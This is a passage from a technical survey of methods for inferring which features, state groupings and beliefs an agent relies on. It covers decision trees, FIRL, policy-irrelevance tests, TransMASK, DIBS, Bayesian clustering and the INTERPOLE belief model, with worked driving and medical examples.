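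Even the most heavily pruned trees predicted more than 90% of actions on average for both controllers, and the next smallest predicted more than 95%. For the second controller, accuracy levelled off at about 97.5%. For comparison, the researchers trained a tree that could choose from only the six correct features. It did somewhat better, but the lightly pruned trees came within 0.25% of it, so searching through 308 candidate features reduced accuracy very little.

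A tree with the wrong features was less accurate than the others and useless as a driver. It described nearby vehicles by their distance, angle, velocity and heading relative to the car, which left out any information about junctions. Somebody who knew little about the task might think these features sensible. A tree trained only on the smallest layout also failed on the others, probably because that layout produced too few arrangements of vehicles. Training only on the largest layout worked well.

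The researchers also let the trees drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, and counted collisions and traffic jams. All but the most heavily pruned trees averaged only one or two failures when copying the first controller and three or four when copying the second. Trees of intermediate size seemed to fail less often than the largest ones, perhaps because they changed acceleration less often. Failing less often would make a tree a better replacement driver, but it isn't evidence that the tree models the original controller more accurately.

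Accuracy and safe driving don't show that the method found the right features. A deterministic controller with five actions sorts states into at most five groups, one for each action, so any conclusion about individual features depends on the restricted library and the preference for small trees. The paper reports how many features each tree uses, but not how many are among the controller's own six. The experiment is good evidence that the library was rich enough to imitate these controllers, but weaker evidence that the method recovers a representation.

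Bewley and colleagues announced a follow-up with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *TripleTree*, Bewley and Lawry analysed such a policy for landing a simulated spacecraft. They fitted a tree with 450 leaves to 100,000 observations and found that the policy's use of the main engine changes abruptly at a vertical speed of zero and at a certain height. But the tree split directly on the eight numbers that the simulator provides, such as height, speed and tilt, so this work did not test feature building. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) then used trees to learn readable reward functions from human feedback.

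### Building features for a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem of choosing features, because many of its methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of features that the user supplies. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduced FIRL, an algorithm that builds the features from simpler components. The user supplies a large collection of these components, such as "in the right lane" or "driving at speed 1", and FIRL joins the relevant ones into conjunctions.

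FIRL alternates between two steps. In the first, it looks for a reward function consistent with the demonstrations and as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. In the second, it fits a regression tree that predicts this reward from the components. Each leaf corresponds to a conjunction of conditions and becomes a feature in the next round. The features become finer in states where they fit the reward badly, and features with similar rewards can merge.

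Levine and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert. The "lawful" expert does not speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" does not speed near police cars. They compared FIRL with maximum margin planning, which uses all the supplied features in a weighted sum. For the lawful driver, FIRL predicted the wrong action in 22.9% of cases, compared with 27.0% for maximum margin planning. The difference in driving was much larger. The expert's average speed was 2.41 and FIRL's was 2.31, but maximum margin planning averaged 1.07 because it soon slowed to the lowest speed and stayed there.

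They also compared FIRL with a version of maximum margin planning that builds extra features but never discards any. This version did no better than the plain one because it kept too many irrelevant features. When it started with only one feature, the result depended on which one. With an indicator for the lowest speed, it matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane. With an indicator for the middle lane, it eventually slowed to the lowest speed again. Matching one summary of the behaviour, such as average speed, is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the expert's features.

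Later methods searched for features in other ways. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) learned a nonlinear reward along with the relevance of each feature, and allowed the demonstrations to be suboptimal. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) also built conjunctions of features, but used a Bayesian method, and predicted taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS records with high accuracy. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) still describes the literature on automatically learning compact reward structures as limited.

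Even if an observer recovered the features of an agent's reward perfectly, they would still have to work out which variables the agent uses to choose its actions. Drivers with the same goal, for example, can base their decisions on different variables.

### Testing whether a variable can be dropped

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, start from variables that already have names and test which of them an agent could ignore. They split the state variables into a set X to keep and a set Y to drop. Y is policy irrelevant at a state s if a single action is optimal in every state that agrees with s on X:

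there is an action a such that Q*(s′,a) ≥ Q*(s′,a′) for every such state s′ and every action a′.

If the observer knows the rewards and transition probabilities, they can solve the task, list every optimal action in each of these states, and check whether the lists share an action. This check is harder if the values come from trial and error. If two actions are equally good whatever the car's colour, small errors in the learned values might make one look better for red cars and the other for blue cars, and the observer would wrongly conclude that colour matters.

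Jong and Stone deal with this by training the agent many times and treating each learned value as a random variable. The steps are:

1. Run Q-learning independently several times, 25 in their experiments.
2. For each state and each pair of actions, use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to judge whether the first action's value is at least as high as the second's. The resulting number p(s,a,a′) tends towards 1 if it is and towards 0 if it isn't. If the values are equal, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
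3. For each action, take the lowest of these numbers over all the alternatives and all the states that differ only in Y. Then take the highest result over actions.
4. Keep Y if the final number is below 0.05, and otherwise treat it as irrelevant at this state.

The table gives some invented test results for the junction car, with everything else in the state held fixed.

| State | Giving way is at least as good | Driving on is at least as good |
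|---|---|---|
| The car is red | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| The car is blue | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The rival is near | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The rival is far away | 0.01 | 0.99 |

For colour, the lowest number is 0.90 for giving way and 0.02 for driving on. The higher of these is 0.90, so the observer can drop colour here. For the rival's distance, the lowest number is 0.01 for both actions, so the observer must keep distance.

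When extra experience is hard to collect, Jong and Stone suggest a Bayesian alternative that needs less data but more computation. The observer uses a single training run to estimate a distribution over the transition probabilities, then draws many possible environments from that distribution and solves each one. The share of these environments in which one action is at least as good as another replaces the result of the Wilcoxon test.

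They tested the method on a simulated taxi in a grid of 25 squares. The state variables are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. The destination should matter only once the passenger is in the taxi. While the passenger was waiting at one corner, the final number was above 0.05 in every square. It was close to 1 where only one move was best and lower where several were equally good. With the passenger on board, it was close to 0 except in four squares, where the walls make north a good move for every destination.

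Testing every set of variables in every state would take too long, so Jong and Stone started with single variables in the states visited on 20 trips. They moved on to a larger set only when the smaller sets inside it had passed. A rule-learning program then extended the results to unvisited states. It found the expected rule about the destination, but it also produced a faulty rule that the taxi's vertical position doesn't matter in the rightmost column when the passenger is on board. This is usually true, because the taxi should go left, but not if the passenger is going to the upper right corner.

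To limit the damage from such mistakes, the researchers gave the agent extra actions instead of simply deleting the variables. Each extra action temporarily hands control to a smaller policy that ignores certain variables. The agent learns from its rewards when to use these actions, and can avoid those whose policies ignore an important variable. On new maps of 100 squares with random walls, agents with the extra actions converged on an optimal policy much faster than agents without them.

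The test shows what the task requires, as does the reward-guided search that de Haan and colleagues used. A particular agent may use something different. For example, where going north and going west are equally good, a taxi might choose between them based on the passenger's destination. The test would class the destination as irrelevant even though this taxi uses it.

An observer can adapt the idea by comparing the agent's action probabilities instead of its action values. If the observer can query the policy, they can change one variable, hold the others fixed and check whether the probabilities change. If they only have recorded behaviour, they need many pairs of states that differ in just that variable, and such pairs may be rare.

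### Learning a mask by gradient

In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) look for the state variables relevant to a human expert's decisions while training a robot to imitate that expert. They assume that each variable is either relevant or irrelevant, and write μ for the relevant variables and η for the rest. The robot doesn't know which variables belong to which group.

A common approach is the information bottleneck, which looks for a latent state z that contains little information about the state but a lot about the action. It minimises

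λ I(s;z) − I(z;a),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the price of storing information. Parekh and colleagues point out that the first part can be divided in two:

I(s;z) = I(μ;z) + I(η;z|μ).

The last term is the extra information about irrelevant variables, which the learner should discard. But the bottleneck also penalizes I(μ;z), the information about relevant variables. If λ is too small, irrelevant details remain, and if it is too large, the latent state loses information needed for choosing actions.

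They also object that the latent state z can collapse into a code for the action. If the state fully determines the action, z cannot contain more information about the action than about the state. For any λ between 0 and 1, the lowest possible loss is then (λ − 1)H(a), where H(a) is the amount of information in the action. A latent state that copies the action reaches this minimum. If λ is above 1, the lowest possible loss is zero, and a latent state that never changes reaches it.

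For example, if the junction car gives way half the time, its action contains one bit of information. Copying the action gives a loss of λ − 1. Storing x − y as one of 16 equally common values takes four bits and gives a loss of 4λ − 1. With λ = 0.1, these losses are −0.9 and −0.6, so minimising the loss selects the copy. The encoder then computes the whole policy, and an observer can learn nothing from the latent state about how the car decides. This is a fault if the observer wants features, but methods for grouping states by action are designed to find this copy.

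*TransMASK* instead computes the latent state as z = Ms, where M is a square weight matrix that is the same in every state. Each row of M holds positive weights that add up to 1, so increasing the weight of one variable reduces the weights of the others. A policy network g′ turns z into an action, and training adjusts both M and g′ to reduce the squared difference between that action and the expert's. Only the constraint on the rows penalises M for keeping variables. Because M can only mix variables in constant proportions, it can't compute most policies by itself, so z is much less likely to collapse into the action.

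The argument that such a mask finds the relevant variables uses the policy's Jacobian, a matrix of how much each part of the action changes when each state variable changes slightly. If a policy sets a car's acceleration to 0.5(y − x), its Jacobian has a single row, with −0.5 for x, 0.5 for y and 0 for the colour. An irrelevant variable always has a column of zeros.

During training, the gradient for the weight Mᵢⱼ is

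sⱼ × Σₖ (g′ₖ(z) − aₖ) × ∂g′ₖ/∂zᵢ,

averaged over the demonstrations. Here k runs over the parts of the action, such as steering and acceleration. If the variable sⱼ helps to explain the remaining errors, the gradient keeps pushing its weight in the same direction. If it doesn't, the pushes tend to cancel out. Because the weights in a row must add up to 1, useful variables grow at the expense of the others. If this works as intended, each row of the mask ends up with its weight on the variables for which the expert's Jacobian is nonzero.

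However, low error does not guarantee this outcome. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole fitted policy is the Jacobian of g′ multiplied by M, and g′ can cancel variables that the mask lets through. Suppose the expert's action is simply s₁ and the mask computes

z₁ = 0.7s₁ + 0.3s₂ and z₂ = 0.4s₁ + 0.6s₂.

If g′ computes 2z₁ − z₂, the result is exactly s₁. The fitted policy then ignores s₂, although the mask gives s₂ almost as much total weight as s₁. Because g′ can undo any invertible mask, many different masks allow the same perfect fit. Whether training finds a sparse mask depends on how the optimisation proceeds. Parekh and colleagues report that it often does, and leave a proof of convergence to future work. An observer who uses the method should therefore inspect the Jacobian of the whole policy as well as the mask.

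The experiments compared TransMASK with plain behavioural cloning and three other methods for learning representations. In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a block, push a block or rotate a cube while ignoring other objects on the table. The researchers used 100 to 150 demonstrations per task and tested each policy 100 times on the original table and 100 times on a different one under changing light. On the original table, TransMASK succeeded most often on all three tasks. With the new table and light, every method's success rate fell by at least 45%. TransMASK still did best in all but one comparison, where a method called CLASS, which had the advantage of training on both tables, was slightly but not significantly ahead.

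On a real robot with 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, TransMASK again had the highest success rates in the original scene, but it was statistically significantly better than only two of the four other methods. After the researchers covered the table with a white sheet, it was significantly better than all of them except CLASS. Overall, the paper reports an advantage over the next best method of up to 15% in familiar scenes and about 9% in changed ones.

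These success rates show that the mask helps robots imitate people, but they are only indirect evidence of which variables it identifies. The paper also shows how one mask's weights changed during training. They were almost uniform at first, then the weights for the table and background shrank towards zero, while those for the robot's position and the outlines of the object and target remained.

The method depends on the state already being divided into meaningful variables. In these experiments, another network provided a box around each object, which fits this assumption fairly well. The state also included general image features from a network called ResNet, which mix many properties of the scene. The mask suppressed most of these features but left small weights on some. Parekh and colleagues think these small weights explain much of the drop in performance on the new table. They also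 warn that the mask may keep irrelevant variables that happen to correlate with the actions in a small set of demonstrations.

### Near-duplicates and missing features

The three methods ask for different kinds of prior knowledge:

| | Tree over built features | Policy-irrelevance test | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | Operations, a depth limit and a loss between actions | Named variables, and either repeated training with rewards or a model of the task | Demonstrations with meaningful variables |
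| What the result describes | The recorded actions | The best actions for the task | The recorded actions |
| Whether a variable can matter in some states only | Yes | Yes | No, the weights are the same everywhere |

The last row matters for agents like the taxi, because a mask would have to keep the destination in every state even though the taxi needs it only in some. The mask also works best for actions that change smoothly. The junction car either gives way or drives on, so a small change in any distance almost never changes its action, and the Jacobian of its policy is zero nearly everywhere.

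All three methods have trouble with two variables that carry almost the same information. A tree tends to use whichever one splits the examples slightly better. Suppose one feature separates the actions at a node perfectly and a near-duplicate gets 1% of cases wrong. With thousands of examples, the tree will choose the first feature. But a node deep in the tree may receive only 50 examples, and the near-duplicate will make no mistakes on them about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). The choice between the two is then arbitrary. A feature's absence from the tree is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores it, unless the observer has checked that no other feature could stand in for it.

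Jong and Stone note that if a state contains two copies of a variable that always matters, each copy passes the policy-irrelevance test given the other, but the pair does not. An observer who tested variables one at a time and dropped every one that passed would lose the information entirely. The procedure avoids this by going on to test larger sets of variables.

Parekh and colleagues discuss a near-duplicate of this kind, where s₂ equals s₁ plus a little noise and the expert uses only s₁. They expect the competition within each row to favour s₁, because giving weight to s₂ adds noise. However, this effect is weak. If s₁ has a variance of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mask has a single row, splitting the weight equally between the two variables raises the mean squared error from 0 to only about 0.0025. With more rows, as in the example above, the policy network can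 remove even this error. A policy that still depends on s₂ may then fail in a new scene where s₂ has a different meaning.

When the feature that the agent uses is missing, the methods can still fit the behaviour with substitutes. Suppose the library contains x and y but not x − y, and the two distances vary independently and evenly over the same range. A tree that had the difference would need only two leaves, but without it the tree has to approximate the boundary x = y by a staircase. With k steps, it needs 2k leaves and misclassifies 1/(4k) of the cases. Ten steps give 20 leaves and an accuracy of 97.5%, which an observer might easily accept.

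A better warning sign is that accuracy keeps rising slowly as the tree grows, and many splits alternate between the same two features. The observer could then add an operation that combines those features and check whether a much smaller tree is as accurate. This wouldn't help if the record lacked the necessary information, as with the features that described nearby vehicles but not junctions.

The policy-irrelevance test and the mask cannot construct a feature that is missing from the record. If the junction car's record left out the rival's distance but included the loudness of the rival's engine, both methods would probably keep the loudness as relevant, and so would a tree. The loudness would predict the car's actions quite well on a road where all engines sound alike, but would fail when a quiet electric car approached. Fitting any of these methods to more records from the same road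 would not expose the mistake, for the same reason that more demonstrations do not fix causal confusion.

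## Grouping states that the agent treats alike

An observer without a good list of candidate features can instead group the states in which the agent behaves the same way. Some methods return such groups, each with its own action probabilities. The groups are unnamed, so the observer still has to work out what their members have in common, but the method doesn't depend on anyone having listed the right features. With unlimited data, the best possible result is the action-distribution partition, which is all that behaviour alone identifies. The observer otherwise has to decide how much the agent's behaviour must differ between two states to put them in separate groups.

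### Compressing an expert's behaviour

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the choice of groups as a compression problem. They look for the grouping φ that minimises

H(φ(S)) + β E[ KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_φ(·|φ(s)) ) ].

The entropy H(φ(S)) is the average amount of information needed to identify the current state's group. The second term measures how poorly the expert's policy π matches a policy π_φ that has only one set of action probabilities per group. Both terms weight states by how often the expert visits them, and β sets how much a poor match counts. If a state may belong to several groups with different probabilities, the mutual information between state and group replaces the entropy.

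Suppose a driver meets three states equally often and gives way with probability 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The table gives information in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Grouping | Description | Misfit | Best when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states together | 0 | 0.289 | Below about 2.25 |
| The first two together | 0.637 | 0.0066 | Between about 2.25 and 70 |
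| All three apart | 1.099 | 0 | Above about 70 |

Merging the first two states replaces 0.9 and 0.8 with their average, 0.85. This shortens the description by 0.46 nats and worsens the fit by 0.0066 nats, so merging is worthwhile as long as β is below 0.46/0.0066, or about 70. Adding the third state to the group shortens the description further but makes the fit far worse.

For a deterministic agent, the critical value of β is 1. If the junction car gives way half the time, merging its two groups shortens the description by ln 2 nats and worsens the fit by the same amount. Any β above 1 therefore gives the action-distribution partition, and any β below 1 puts every state in one group.

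Abel and colleagues' algorithm, DIBS, starts from a random grouping and repeats three steps until almost nothing changes:

1. Move each state s to the group with the highest value of ln ρ − β KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_φ), where ρ is the share of visits that fall in the group.
2. Recompute each group's share of visits.
3. Set each group's action probabilities to the average over its members, weighted by visits.

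The first step uses no information about a state except its action probabilities, so states with identical probabilities always move together. But the result can be a local minimum. If the three states in the example are ever in separate groups, they stay there for every positive β, because the groups are equally large and each state's own group fits it perfectly. An observer should therefore run the algorithm from many starting points and compare the final scores.

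The main experiment used Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid with walls, where the expert makes a random move 5% of the time and the best move otherwise. DIBS found four groups of states with β = 1, five with β = 2 and nine with β = 20, and all three groupings supported a policy about as good as the expert's. Two groups supported a policy nearly as good, but a single group lost about 0.45 in value in a task where the only reward is 1. Good performance is therefore weak evidence for any particular grouping.

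A small misfit does not guarantee good performance either. Abel and colleagues bound the loss in value by √(2k) times the largest possible value, where k is the average divergence, but this bound fails when mistakes accumulate. Suppose an expert earns one point per step by staying on a ledge, and a copy steps off for good with probability 0.01 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's value is 100 and the copy's is about 50. The divergence is 0.01, so the bound would limit the loss to about 14, but the actual loss is about 50.

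*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) argues that groups fitted to an expert's actions can represent only the policies they were trained on, so an agent can't use them to plan for new tasks. Its method predicts learned action values instead. The limitation is serious for an engineer who wants a reusable representation, but minor for an observer who wants to describe one agent's current policy.

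In Breakout, Abel and colleagues replaced the groups with 25 continuous latent variables and trained a second network to redraw the screen from them. The redrawn screens lost the paddle's position and the bricks' shape when β was low, and kept more of both when it was high. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* warns that these screens may show what is easy to redraw rather than everything the latent variables contain.

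### Deciding from counts

DIBS needs the expert's exact action probabilities, but most observers have only counts, such as nine times giving way in ten visits.

A Bayesian observer can compare two explanations of the counts from two states, one in which the states share a single probability of giving way and one in which each has its own. If every value of each probability is equally plausible beforehand, the counts change the odds between the explanations as follows.

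| Visits to each state | Car gives way in 90% and 80% of visits | Car gives way in 90% of visits to both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 to 1 for sharing | 3 to 1 for sharing |
| 100 | 1.15 to 1 for sharing | 9 to 1 for sharing |
| 1,000 | About 17 million to 1 against sharing | About 30 to 1 for sharing |

With few visits, one shared probability explains the behaviour in two states better than two separate ones, even when the observed frequencies differ, because a second probability adds unnecessary complexity. As visits accumulate, the misfit from sharing grows and eventually outweighs the gain in simplicity. The number of records therefore sets the trade-off between simplicity and fit, as β does in compression. Evidence against sharing grows much faster than evidence for it, so an observer who considered sharing unlikely at the start may take a long time to group two states that really are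 alike.

### Inferring groups and hidden actions together

Šošić and colleagues apply this reasoning to many states at once, in the harder case where the observer sees only the states. Each group has a local controller, which is a list of action probabilities. Before seeing any data, the observer gives each controller a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such lists. Its parameter α has the same effect as having already seen every action α times. With α = 1, all lists are equally plausible at first. After the car has given way in nine of ten visits, the estimated probability of giving way is (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.83.

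The unknowns are the actions, the controllers and the groups. Gibbs sampling draws each in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others:

1. For each recorded movement from s to s′, draw an action a with probability proportional to θ(a) T(s′|s,a), where θ is the controller of the group that contains s and T is the transition model.
2. For each group, count the actions drawn in its states, add α to each count, and draw a new controller from the resulting Dirichlet distribution.
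3. For each state, draw a group with probability proportional to the group's prior weight times the probability its controller gives to the actions drawn in that state.

Suppose a car slows slightly, which is three times as likely if the car is giving way as if it is driving on. If the current controller gives way with probability 0.2, the weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for giving way and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for driving on, so the sampler draws "give way" with probability 0.6/1.4 ≈ 0.43. After many rounds, the sampler draws each grouping with a frequency proportional to its posterior probability (its probability given the data).

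A collapsed version skips the second step by averaging over all possible controllers. Successive draws are then less alike, so the sampler needs fewer rounds, but it can no longer draw the actions within a group in parallel.

The first step relies on the fixed transition model T. If T were unconstrained, the slowing car's behaviour could be explained equally well by the action of driving on, with a T in which driving on slows cars down. Šošić and colleagues suggest that a physical model with a few unknown parameters might also be enough to rule out such explanations. Moderate errors in T have a limited effect because the method uses one movement at a time, whereas a planning method would accumulate the errors over many steps.

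### Letting the number of groups vary

The third step needs a prior over groupings. Since the observer seldom knows the number of groups, one option is the Chinese restaurant process, which allows any number. Each state joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant γ. With γ = 1, the expected number of groups before the observer sees any actions is about 5 for 100 states and 7.5 for 1,000.

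This prior does not depend on where the states are. In a continuous space the agent almost never returns to the same state, so each recorded state comes with a single action, which reveals very little. With 24 possible actions and α = 1, the odds that two states with the same action share a controller are 1.92 to 1. If the actions differ, the odds are 0.96 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

*Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* (Blei and Frazier, 2009) solved the general form of this problem by linking items to each other instead of assigning them to groups. Each state has one link, which goes to another state with probability proportional to a function f of their distance, or to itself with probability proportional to a constant ν. States connected by a chain of links form a group.

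Šošić and colleagues use f(d) = 0.99 exp(−d²) + 0.01 and infer ν from the data, which averaged 0.024 in their main experiment. If a state has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 3, the weights are 0.374 for the near neighbour, 0.010 for the far one and 0.024 for the state itself, so it links to the near neighbour about 92% of the time. The constant 0.01 keeps long links possible, which matters if an agent does the same thing in two distant places. When a link would join two groups, the sampler multiplies its weight by the odds for sharing, calculated from all the actions in both groups as in the table above.

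A new state can change how old states are grouped, even if no one has observed an action there, because it may connect them. Blei and Frazier consider this reasonable for some problems. For example, discovering a city between two others should change our estimate of how easily a disease travels between them. But this is awkward for prediction, because every new state would require a new analysis. Šošić and colleagues therefore keep the groups fixed after the demonstrations and give each new state the controller of its nearest recorded neighbour.

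### Results on simulated agents

The main test used the circling agent that can tell only sixteen regions apart and has eight controllers. It has 24 directions to choose from and picks at random among the best one and its two neighbours. The observer had ten paths of 100 steps each, and Šošić and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times.

A model that ignored distances did barely better than an untrained one, even though it had the correct number of controllers. All the models that favoured grouping nearby states captured the behaviour reasonably well. The distance-dependent process was the most accurate, although it also had to infer the number of controllers. Its posterior had a clear peak at the true number, and its errors were largest at the borders between regions.

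The researchers wrote the agent themselves, so they knew the correct grouping in advance, and the result is encouraging. But the agent suited the method well, because its regions were compact and ordinary distance in the plane was a good guide to which states belonged together. The grouping would be much harder to recover if the agent's decisions depended on something else, such as whether a coordinate is odd or even.

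Šošić and colleagues also tested what happens when the observer's transition model is wrong. The agent had eight actions, but the observer assumed 24 and used randomly distorted transition probabilities. With 1,000 paths, the method's predictions of the next state were less sensitive to the distortion than those of the reward-based methods, and they varied less between runs. The researchers couldn't compare the inferred action probabilities with the true ones, because the observer's actions no longer matched the agent's.

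### Features that states can share

A grouping puts each state in exactly one group. If a driver responds to a slow car ahead and also to a car in the next lane, the observer needs separate groups for neither, either and both. Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, let states share features instead. They model a recorded state z as

z = s₁F₁ + s₂F₂ + … + s_K F_K + noise,

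where each feature F_k is a pattern in the recorded state and s_k, between 0 and 1, is its strength. Every feature has its own action probabilities, and the agent's policy is their average, weighted by the strengths. Suppose one feature leads to braking with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If their strengths are 0.6 and 0.2, the driver brakes with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

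The number of features K is also unknown, so Hahn and Zoubir give the features an Indian buffet process prior, which allows unlimited features but makes only a finite number active. Gibbs sampling then adds, changes and removes features while sampling the model's other unknowns. The averaging is restrictive because no combination of features can make an action more likely than the single most favourable feature does. Groups avoid this restriction because each has its own controller.

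In simulations with 5 to 18 true features and 80 training examples, the method predicted more than 90% of new actions when there were fewer than 15 features and little noise. With many features and strong noise, accuracy was slightly below 70%. With 18 features and moderate noise, the inferred number of features was off by four on average, perhaps because fewer features were enough to explain some of the simulated data. The simulated data came from distributions similar to the method's own priors, which made the test easier.

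Hahn and Zoubir then studied drivers in two recordings from KITTI, a collection of traffic data from a car with a laser scanner. They turned each scan into a 21 by 65 grid of heights and combined it with the previous scan to include information about speeds. They labelled the driver's actions from the measured acceleration.

In the first recording, the driver follows another car through a traffic jam. The method inferred 31 features and predicted 74% of the held-out actions. Several features were easy to interpret. For example, the driver accelerated when the car ahead was pulling away, and decelerated when the car ahead was slower. In another feature, the driver decelerated when the car ahead was speeding up but still close. The second recording contains a lane change. For this one, the method inferred 17 features and predicted 73% of the actions.

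These accuracies on held-out frames are hard to interpret. Always predicting the most common action would have scored 46% in the first recording and 48% in the second. In the second, the method got all 29 lane-change frames right but only 3 of the 13 frames in which the driver accelerated. Hahn and Zoubir also chose the test frames at random from recordings with ten frames per second. Most test frames therefore had a nearly identical training frame a tenth of a second away, so the test shows little about how the driver would behave on another day.

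The features also depend on choices that the data do not determine. Each frame contains 2,730 grid values but only one action, so a model fitted to both will mostly describe the road. To offset this, Hahn and Zoubir multiplied the action's log-likelihood by the number of grid values. They also set a prior that favoured fewer features, and merged features with a correlation above 0.9. The number of features, 31, depends partly on these settings, and nobody checked the features against what the driver was attending to.

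### More than one plausible grouping

Reporting only the most probable grouping hides how probable the alternatives are. In the earlier example with ten visits to each state, the odds are 2.3 to 1 that the two states belong together, which leaves a 31% chance that they belong apart. If an auditor's decision depends on whether the agent treats the two states alike, that chance matters more than the best guess.

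The sampler's draws contain this information, and an observer can safely summarise them by averaging the predicted action probabilities for each state. Averaging the controllers across draws doesn't work, because group 1 in one draw may be group 2 in the next. Using a single draw doesn't work either, because, as Šošić and colleagues note, it does not represent the whole posterior.

A common summary is a table of how often each pair of states shares a group. *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) compares such tables with credible balls. A credible ball is the smallest set of groupings around the best one that has, say, 95% of the probability. The tables understated the uncertainty in every comparison the paper discusses.

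Such a table also can't show which states tend to change groups together. Suppose the junction car has met fast rivals only a few times, so grouping by distance and grouping by arrival time are about equally probable. The fast-rival states are neighbours and tend to switch groups together, but the table would show only many separate pairs with probabilities near 50%. *Beyond point estimation* (2025) summarises the posterior by a few weighted groupings, chosen to differ from one another. Here it could return both groupings, each with a weight of about a half, and the observer could then set up a state where the two groupings predict different actions.

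Page, Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering*, look for the largest set of items that are grouped the same way in at least a chosen share of the draws, such as 95%. They leave the remaining items unassigned and report how uncertain each one is. For the circling agent, this would probably group the states in the middle of each region and leave those near the borders unassigned. Page and colleagues warn that any such summary is misleading if the model is poor or the sampler has not explored the posterior properly.

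Even a correct posterior can depend more on the prior than on the agent's behaviour, especially in states the agent has never visited. Suppose the record has no state in which the car is 15 metres from the junction and the rival is 20 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. It does have two states with the car at the same distance. In one, the rival was 20 metres away, travelling at 5 metres per second, and the car drove on. In the other, the rival was 12 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the car gave way.

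If the observer measures speed in metres per second, the new state is 5 units from the first record and 8 from the second, so the nearest-neighbour rule predicts that the car will drive on. In kilometres per hour, the speed difference becomes 18 units, so the second record is nearer and the rule predicts that the car will give way. The prediction changes with the observer's units even though the car's behaviour is the same. Repeating the analysis with other distance measures and other values of α and ν shows which groups depend on these choices.

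## Recovering the beliefs of an agent that sees only part of the state

A doctor acts on a patient's history, not just today's test result. An observer could treat each full history as a separate state, but histories rarely repeat. In the Alzheimer's records that Hüyük and colleagues studied, each visit has 12 possible outcomes, so three visits allow 12³ = 1,728 histories, more than the number of patients analysed.

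The observer therefore looks for a summary that the agent carries from one step to the next, and must recover its starting value, the rule that updates it after each action and observation, and a readout. A recurrent network can learn all three, but its internal numbers have no predefined meaning. The methods in this section fix the meaning of each number in advance by assuming that the summary is a belief state.

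### A belief update that may be wrong

Hüyük and colleagues call their method INTERPOLE. At each step the doctor takes an action a and observes an outcome z, then replaces the old belief b with a new one:

b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ b(s) T(s′|s,a) O(z|a,s′).

T is the probability of moving from hidden state s to s′, O is the probability of the outcome, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, but T, O and the starting belief b₁ are the doctor's own assumptions, which may be wrong.

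Suppose a patient is either healthy or ill and stays that way, and the doctor starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The test is wrong for 40% of healthy patients, as the doctor knows. It also misses 40% of ill patients, but the doctor thinks it misses only 20%. After a negative result, the doctor's belief that the patient is healthy is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

A second negative result raises it to 0.9. A doctor who knew the real error rates would assign 0.6 after one negative result and 0.69 after two.

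The policy gives each action a a mean vector μₐ, which is a point in the same space as the beliefs. The closer the current belief is to an action's point, the more likely the action:

π(a|b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σ_c exp(−η‖b − μ_c‖²).

Here c runs over all the actions, and a larger η makes the choices more consistent. Suppose η is 20 and the doctor can either declare the patient healthy, which has the point (1, 0), or test again, which has the point (0.8, 0.2). After one negative result the belief is (0.75, 0.25). Its squared distance is 0.125 from the first point and 0.005 from the second, so the weights are e^(−2.5) = 0.082 and e^(−0.1) = 0.905. The doctor declares the patient healthy with probability 0.082/0.987, or about 0.08. After two negative results the belief is halfway between the points, so the probability is 0.5.

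Beliefs equally distant from two points form a decision boundary, which in this example is the single value 0.9. With three hidden states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and straight boundaries divide it into regions, each with its own most likely action. A fitted boundary can make vague advice more precise. If a guideline tells doctors to test further when the risk is "significant", the boundary estimates the risk at which they do so.

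### Fitting the beliefs and the boundaries together

The observer chooses the hidden states and then has to estimate T, O, b₁, η and the mean vectors. If the record included the patient's true condition s at every step, the likelihood for one patient would be

∏ₜ π(aₜ|bₜ) × b₁(s₁) ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) O(zₜ|aₜ,sₜ₊₁).

The first product concerns the doctor's actions and the rest concerns the patient's results. Since the conditions are missing, the method uses a version of expectation-maximisation:

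1. Start from random parameter values.
2. With the current parameters, calculate how probable each hidden state was at each visit, using the patient's whole record, later visits included.
3. Average the logarithm of the likelihood over these probabilities, add the logarithm of the prior, and adjust all the parameters by gradient ascent to increase the total.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the total stops rising.

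An action depends on the belief, which depends on every earlier update, so the gradient has to pass back through all of them, as when training a recurrent network. Hüyük and colleagues proved that if the policy came from optimal action values instead, computing a single gradient would take at least as much work as solving a POMDP.

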